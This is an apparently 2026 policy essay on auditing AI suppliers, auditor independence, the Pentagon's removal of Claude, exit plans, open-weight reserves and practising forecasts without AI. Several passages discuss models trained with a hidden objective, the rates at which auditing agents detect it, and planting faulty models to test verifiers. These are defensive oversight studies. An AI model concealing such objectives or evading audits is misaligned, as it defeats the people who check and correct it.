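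The Netherlands Court of Audit has gone further and examined individual systems. In 2022 it audited nine algorithms, ranging from simple to complex, that Dutch government bodies used. Three met all its basic requirements, and the other six had faults including poor control over how well the algorithm worked, possible bias, and weak protection against unauthorised access. A 2024 survey by the same office counted 433 AI systems in use or on trial in central government. The bodies using them had not assessed the risks of more than half, and only 5% were in the public register of algorithms.

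Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023 and found that 37% were using AI and 70% described a lack of skills as a barrier to using it. The same shortage makes it harder for them to check the AI they already use.

All this evidence concerns whether institutions know which systems they have and have taken basic precautions, not how often the systems are wrong. Most of these systems are ordinary software or narrow models whose methods an expert could follow, so systems that exceed human knowledge will be harder to audit.

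An audit office could still learn a lot about the finance ministry without understanding its model. It could compare the ministry's saved forecasts with the accounts, plant errors in a draft and count how many the economists catch, and read the records of what the AI critic flagged. It could find out whether anyone has ever withheld a forecast. If the ministry could not produce these records, that would itself be a serious finding.

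The audit office's powers usually do not extend to the supplier. The office can compel an official to hand over a document, but the training records belong to a private company that may be in another country. When the ministry signs the contract, it can require the supplier to give the audit office access or to provide a recent outside audit of the version the ministry uses. The ministry will have much less bargaining power once it cannot produce a budget without the model.

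### A gap in the rules for bank models

Banks have had to audit their models for longer than most institutions. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued guidance that covers any model a bank uses in its decisions. Under the guidance, someone who did not build the model should check whether its theory makes sense, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened. The regulators call this "effective challenge", and they expect the challengers to know enough to find faults and to have enough influence to get them fixed.

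The regulators revised the guidance in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues report that the new version excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical model that a bank uses to score loan applicants, but not a language model that reads the applications and recommends a decision.

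Instead of excluding language models, the regulators could have dropped the requirement to examine a model's theory and kept the requirement to compare its predictions with outcomes, which works for any model. The exclusion does have some logic. A validator can examine the theory behind a formula with 20 variables, but there may be no comparable theory behind a language model's recommendation. Banks also remain responsible for managing their risks in general, and separate rules cover supplier failures.

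### Auditors who depend on the audited

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to rate them. A bank could show a security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, so an agency that was too strict lost business. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The agencies also made honest mistakes, including underestimating how far house prices could fall across the country at once.

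Choosing between auditors can produce misleading results even if none of them is dishonest. Suppose an AI model has a serious fault, and each competent auditor has a 20% chance of missing it. If the supplier hires three auditors, who make their mistakes independently, and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that the public sees a clean report is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

A rule that suppliers must publish every audit they commission would largely remove this effect.

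METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than the rating agencies had. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

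An auditor that takes no money still depends on companies for access. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it contested redactions. An auditor that companies can replace has to consider whether contesting a redaction is worth the risk of losing future access.

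Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI also approves the individual assessors in many cases. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Transluce's terms allow OpenAI to screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if OpenAI rejected someone for being too critical. Goodfire's independence can be questioned for a different reason. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down.

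Dependence has not stopped auditors from publishing unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claim that the danger from AI automating research was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR greater access. This case shows that a company can keep working with an auditor after a critical review, though one case cannot show how many criticisms auditors have softened.

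### Too few auditors, and too much to read

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, while six people at a leading AI company will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell sells security services, but his point about the volume of documents is hard to dispute.

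Auditors, like other overloaded institutions, have responded by handing work to AI. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days each at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They acknowledged in their report that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones.

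Auditors who rely on AI agents have a verification gap of their own. If the agents overlook an incident, the people who read their summaries will probably never hear of it. Agents built on the audited company's own model are especially risky because they may share the blind spots the audit is meant to find.

Anthropic measured how well AI agents could do such work in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), using the model with the hidden objective. A single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. If one model in ten had a hidden objective of this kind and the agents never raised a false alarm, a clean report from the combined investigation would lower the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 6%. Newer agents are much more capable, but the people relying on them need an up-to-date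 detection rate to judge how much a clean report lowers that chance.

The shortage of experts also means that the same few organisations audit many of the suppliers. METR, for example, works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss some type of fault, they will probably miss it at both companies, and clean reports on both will provide little more assurance than a clean report on one.

### Licensed verifiers and other remedies

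The most direct remedy is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers changed the rules:

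- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had other people repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were accurate.

These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment made all the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most, but it is still much better evidence than anything available for AI. The third change is the hardest to copy. A second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but there may be no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe.

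Brundage and colleagues propose several similar safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for lenient ones. People would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the board that the United States set up after Enron and other accounting scandals to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

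Hadfield and Clark (2026), whose proposal Bodkin and colleagues summarise, would go further and have governments require AI developers to be checked by private regulators. The government would decide what results it wanted and license firms to verify that developers achieved them. Private firms could pay enough to attract experts and could update their methods faster than a legislature can. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies these firms would regulate.

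A licence alone would not prevent a repeat of the rating agencies' failure. US regulators had officially recognised the main agencies for decades before 2008, and this recognition brought them business without making them more accurate. If developers could choose their private regulator, the strictest ones would again lose customers. The proposal therefore depends on whether the government can spot a lax private regulator and is willing to revoke its licence.

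Governments could test verifiers the way a ministry can test its economists. They could commission models with planted faults, like the one with the hidden objective, and mix them with the verifiers' ordinary work. A verifier that missed too many of the faults would lose its licence. Officials would not need to understand every commercial model to do this, because they would know what was wrong with the planted ones. The test would work only if verifiers could not tell the planted models from real ones, and passing it would not prove that they could find a fault nobody had thought to plant.

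Public purchasing could bring some of these changes sooner than a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts, especially in areas such as health and defence. A single finance ministry has little influence over a large AI supplier, but 20 ministries demanding the same audit terms would be harder to refuse. The ministries could also ask to choose the auditor jointly, which would make the auditor less dependent on the supplier's goodwill.

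## Keeping the ability to switch or do without

A finance ministry can hold its AI supplier to strict audit terms only if it can leave a supplier that refuses them. The best-documented case of an institution leaving an AI supplier is the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude in 2026.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the US Department of Defense wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and on 27 February 2026, the day before the US and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems.

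MeriTalk reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told a conference he expected "minimal" disruption. The department had already begun to deploy OpenAI's models, and he thought people would work with them in much the same way. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, was more cautious, saying in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month just to start replacing the products in use in Iran.

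Pentagon staff and contractors interviewed by Reuters for an article in Military Times described a harder change. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built to sift through data. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government, said certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven, which used prompts and workflows made with Claude.

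Staff had to adjust too. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that installing a different model is simple, but staff had spent months learning which of Claude's answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but later memos moved it to 2 September and then 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Contractors first had to find where they were using Claude, which is difficult when a company buys software from a firm that built it on another firm's product.

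On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October an official confirmed to the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the work told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and sources described Claude as part of Maven (BBC account carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). If these people are right, Claude stayed in use about a month past the original deadline. Their account of Maven is hard to reconcile with Michael's, and no public record shows which is correct.

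The removal took just over seven months, even though the department had a huge budget, an order from the top and several rival models to choose from. This is strong evidence of supplier dependence. However, some of the delay was deliberate, so seven months is a poor measure of how long the technical work had to take. Reuters found staff who were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope that the two sides would settle.

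The case is much weaker evidence about doing without AI, because models from OpenAI, Google and xAI replaced Claude. The staff who worked in Excel came closest to doing without it, but nobody has published how much slower or less accurate they were. The case also came early. Anthropic had won approval for classified work only in late 2024, so many of the people who lost Claude would have remembered doing the job without it.

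There is also no good public evidence on whether the replacements are better or worse. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. One contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and the contractor disliked the order, so neither is neutral.

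### Several suppliers

Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, because that model could also have fallen behind its rivals. That lesson does not depend on who was right in the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that the defence company Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban and said it did not depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work.

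A second supplier protects an institution against an outage, a price rise, a dispute or a ban. Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If a fifth of each model's downtime comes from a cloud company they both use, both will be down together for about 18 hours. That is still much less than 88 hours, but most of the remaining risk comes from a company the institution may never have heard of.

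A second supplier gives much less protection against wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If the ministry replaces a model that underestimates recessions, the new one might underestimate them too.

The second model also has to be ready. If certification takes a year, a contract for an uncertified model would be little use in an emergency. The ministry could give the second model a tenth of the real work and have it produce the full forecast in the background each quarter. The ministry's economists would then learn the model's typical mistakes, and the model would have a track record by the time they needed it. The ministry would pay for two contracts, two security reviews and extra staff time. It might also lose a discount for buying everything from one company.

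### Exit plans

An exit plan sets out how an institution would stop using a supplier while keeping its own service going. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires such plans for outside technology services that support important functions. A firm has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan. Contracts must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running.

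These rules would normally cover an AI model that a bank rents over the internet and uses to assess loans. They do not cover a finance ministry, but a ministry could write the same terms into its contract. The Pentagon's experience suggests what its plan should contain:

- a list of every program that uses the model, including programs bought from other companies
- the prompts, workflows and test cases that staff have built, in a form that another model can use
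- an alternative that has already passed the security review
- the time each step took when somebody last tried it.

The list is hard to complete. If a ministry uses 60 programs, and each has an independent 5% chance of relying on the model without anyone having recorded it, the chance that the list is complete is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Switching the model off for an hour on a quiet day would probably reveal more of these programs than a questionnaire would.

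Exit plans protect against a sudden break with a supplier and are relatively cheap to write. Testing them is expensive, and an institution may be tempted to count a meeting about the plan as a test. A plan that was sound when written can also be useless two years later, after staff have built 200 new workflows around the model.

The plan should also cover returning to a system after leaving it. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in its challenge to broader restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September, according to a second MeriTalk report. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed this on 18 November. If the ban ended, contractors who had deleted everything they built with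 Claude would have to start again.

### Rules for critical suppliers

If hundreds of banks use the same supplier, their exit plans may all name the same few alternatives, which might not be able to take on so many customers at once. Regulators can respond by supervising the supplier directly. EU authorities have designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under DORA, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

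The UK has a similar system, the critical third parties regime. HM Treasury decides which companies fall under it, and three financial regulators oversee the services those companies provide that matter to the whole financial system. The regulators can gather information, assess how well a supplier would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for suppliers. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

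None of the nine designated companies is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell AI models through their clouds, but the regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic, so designating a company does not automatically bring its AI models under supervision. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most to UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

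Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers under the Critical Third Parties regime by the end of 2026. In April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). That month, Breeden confirmed in a letter to the committee that an AI company could come under the regime if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The committee welcomed the July designations but noted that the government may need to add specific AI firms as banks use more AI (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*).

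A government that waits for clear evidence of danger may act too late, because the Bank expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, and the first designations came 18 months after the regime's rules took effect. There are still reasons to wait. Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use the most advanced AI in ways that would threaten the whole system, and supervising a company takes skilled staff whom regulators need elsewhere.

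This kind of supervision mainly protects against outages. It does not establish whether a model's answers are right, and it would not stop a government from banning a supplier. Banks also remain responsible for their own contingency plans (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026).

### Models that a supplier cannot take away

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an institution can run it on its own computers. Some of these models are also built by public institutions. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained one such language model, Apertus, and released it in 2025.

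A ministry with its own copy of a model's weights can keep using the model if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or falls out with the government. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, so its records of how well the model has performed stay relevant. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Running the model for hundreds of staff is much more expensive. The ministry would need specialised computers, engineers to maintain them and its own security tests, and it would probably have to accept a less capable model than the best commercial ones.

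Owning a copy removes only some of the developer's influence. The Washington appeals court accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude because it had trained the model and could in theory send out updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). With a downloaded model, the ministry decides whether to install updates, but any bias or hidden flaw from training comes with the download.

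An open-weight model therefore works well as a reserve. The ministry could use a commercial model every day and test each quarter how much worse its forecasts would be with the open-weight model. If the difference were 0.1% of GDP, the ministry could leave its supplier with little loss of accuracy. A public model that nobody had tested on budget forecasts would provide much less security.

### Practising without AI

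All these measures replace one AI system with another. They do not help if every available model has the same fault, or if an attack makes the ministry distrust all of them. In those cases, people have to be able to do at least part of the job themselves.

Armed forces already keep some old methods for this reason. The US Naval Academy had dropped celestial navigation, in which sailors work out their position from the sun and stars, but brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS. The method is slower and much less precise than GPS, but it still gives sailors a rough position when GPS is unavailable.

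A ministry could choose its fallback in a similar way. Its economists could not produce all 4,000 lines of the forecast by hand, but they might manage the 150 that parliament needs to pass a budget. The ministry should agree on these lines with parliament in advance, because a committee used to monthly figures for every region may otherwise treat a basic forecast as a failure.

The economists could then practise once a year by producing the short forecast from raw data without any AI, while a separate team ran the model as usual and kept its results sealed. This drill protects against loss of skill. It might also reveal that customs records now arrive in a format only the model can read, or that the only person with the password to the old spreadsheets has retired.

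Twelve economists working for three weeks would use 36 weeks of staff time, most of a year's work for one person. The hand-made forecast will also usually be worse than the model's, and some people will see the drill as a waste. Financial regulators are moving in a related direction. Breeden wrote that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its operational tests of the financial sector. An industry group had also published two scenarios for firms to practise, but these involve attackers who use AI rather than the loss of AI.

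### Keeping people who can do the job

A drill needs people who know how to do the work, and their number falls even if the ministry never dismisses anyone. Suppose 40 economists produced the forecast by hand before the ministry adopted the model, and each year 10% of those remaining leave. After n years, 40 × 0.9ⁿ will remain.

| Years since the model took over | Economists left who did the job unaided | Share of the original 40 |
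|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 90% |
| 3 | 29 | 73% |
| 5 | 24 | 59% |
| 7 | 19 | 48% |
| 10 | 14 | 35% |
| 15 | 8 | 21% |

Fewer than half of the staff remain after seven years. If the short forecast needs 12 people, the ministry loses the ability to produce it in the twelfth year, although no single year's departures would have looked alarming. These figures may be too optimistic because people who stay can lose skill without practice, though the evidence is mixed for experienced staff.

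At the same rate of departures, 1.2 of the 12 leave each year, so the ministry has to train only about six new people every five years to keep the number at 12. The trainees would need to build forecasts themselves, since they would learn much less from watching the model do it.

Suppose that practice, training and upkeep of the old spreadsheets cost €300,000 a year, and that they reduce the cost of going back to human forecasters from €25 million to €5 million. The annual expense is then worthwhile if the chance of being forced to go back is more than 1.5% a year (0.3 / 20). This calculation leaves out the harm of having no reliable forecast during the rebuilding, which would justify the expense at an even lower risk. But if the ministry could always switch to another good model, it might never need to go back, and the money would be better spent on a second supplier.

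### Bringing knowledge back to people

An institution that retains its staff keeps what people knew before the model arrived. If it stopped using the model, it would still lose whatever the model had discovered since then, unless someone could teach those discoveries to the staff.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with chess. AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. The researchers looked for ideas in it that human players did not have, and then tried to pass them on:

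1. They compared AlphaZero's internal activations when it followed a line of play it preferred with those for a line it had considered and rejected. They searched for a pattern that was stronger in the preferred line, and treated each such pattern as a possible concept.
2. They checked whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. If the weaker version did not improve on new positions of the same kind, they dropped the concept.
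3. They checked whether it was new by comparing it with patterns from human games and from AlphaZero's own games. They kept concepts that the human games explained less well.
4. They chose chess positions that showed each remaining concept clearly and turned them into puzzles.

Four top grandmasters then took a test in three phases. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen in those positions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so they had to work them out from examples. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last phase than in the first.

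This is encouraging because it shows that people can gain some knowledge from a machine even if nobody can put it into words. But the study was very small, with four grandmasters who each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. If the teaching had done nothing and ties were impossible, all four would still have improved by luck about one time in 16. A player who solves 40% of puzzles and faces 24 before the lesson and 24 after could easily see their score change by 14 percentage points by chance.

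The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who did the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the players may have improved because they got used to unusual positions or because the later puzzles were easier. The test measured agreement with AlphaZero soon after the lesson, not whether the grandmasters remembered the concepts a year later or won more games.

Chess is also an unusually favourable subject. AlphaZero's results prove that its moves are good, and a position contains everything a player needs to know. If researchers found a new pattern in the ministry's model, they would not know at first whether it was a discovery or a mistake, so the economists would have to test it on old data before learning it. A simple relationship, such as one between container bookings and VAT receipts, might pass the test and stay useful after the model was gone, but a judgement that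 depends on thousands of small influences might be impossible to teach.

The method requires access to the model's activations, so the ministry would need an open-weight model or a cooperative supplier. A supplier has little commercial reason to help, since each lesson makes the ministry less dependent on its product.

### When leaving is legal but no longer practical

For 20 years, a minister may keep the legal right to cancel the model's contract while gradually losing the ability to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar distinction to humanity as a whole. In their account, a gradual loss of human influence becomes an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to restore it, so formal rights that nobody could act on would not be enough to prevent one.

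For a single institution, the distinction comes down to time. Leaving is possible in practice if

time needed to restore an acceptable service ≤ notice given + time the institution can go without it.

Suppose the supplier has to give three months' notice and parliament would tolerate a budget one month late. The ministry then has four months to replace the model. It can switch suppliers if moving to a tested second model takes two months, but if hiring and training enough economists would take 14 months, it cannot do without AI, even if its contract allows it to.

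The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, later extended the deadline, and kept using Claude in a war during that time. It therefore never found out what would have happened if access had ended on the first day. The March order allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", and only the chief information officer could grant them, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Each exemption request is in effect a written admission that a unit cannot do without the technology, so an auditor could learn a lot from these requests about where the military depends on AI.

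A ministry can collect the same information from its annual drill. Any team could ask for the model back if it wrote down what it could not do and why. The ministry should also record how long the forecast took. Suppose it takes three weeks in the first year, four in the third and five in the fifth. If the budget timetable allows six weeks and the trend continues, the ministry then has about two years to train more people or simplify the work.

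The results should include two scores, one against the standard that applied before the model came into use and one against today's. If the economists fail both, they have lost skill or staff, and training would help. If they meet only the old standard, they are as good as before, but people now expect more than they can deliver. In that case, the ministry might do better to ask parliament which of the newer figures it needs.

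Some drills will make an institution look more independent than it is. Staff may use AI without permission. In the pilot of a programming experiment, a third of one group did so even though researchers had asked them not to. The data may also have gone through an AI system before it reached the staff. A drill in a quiet year is a poor test of how they would manage in a recession, when old relationships between taxes and spending no longer hold. The ministry could partly deal with this by running some drills on data from past crises and giving the economists only a day's notice.

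If officials refuse to hold even a sealed, three-week drill because they cannot spare anyone who knows how to forecast, the ministry has probably already lost the ability to do without the model. It could still start with a drill covering a single tax.
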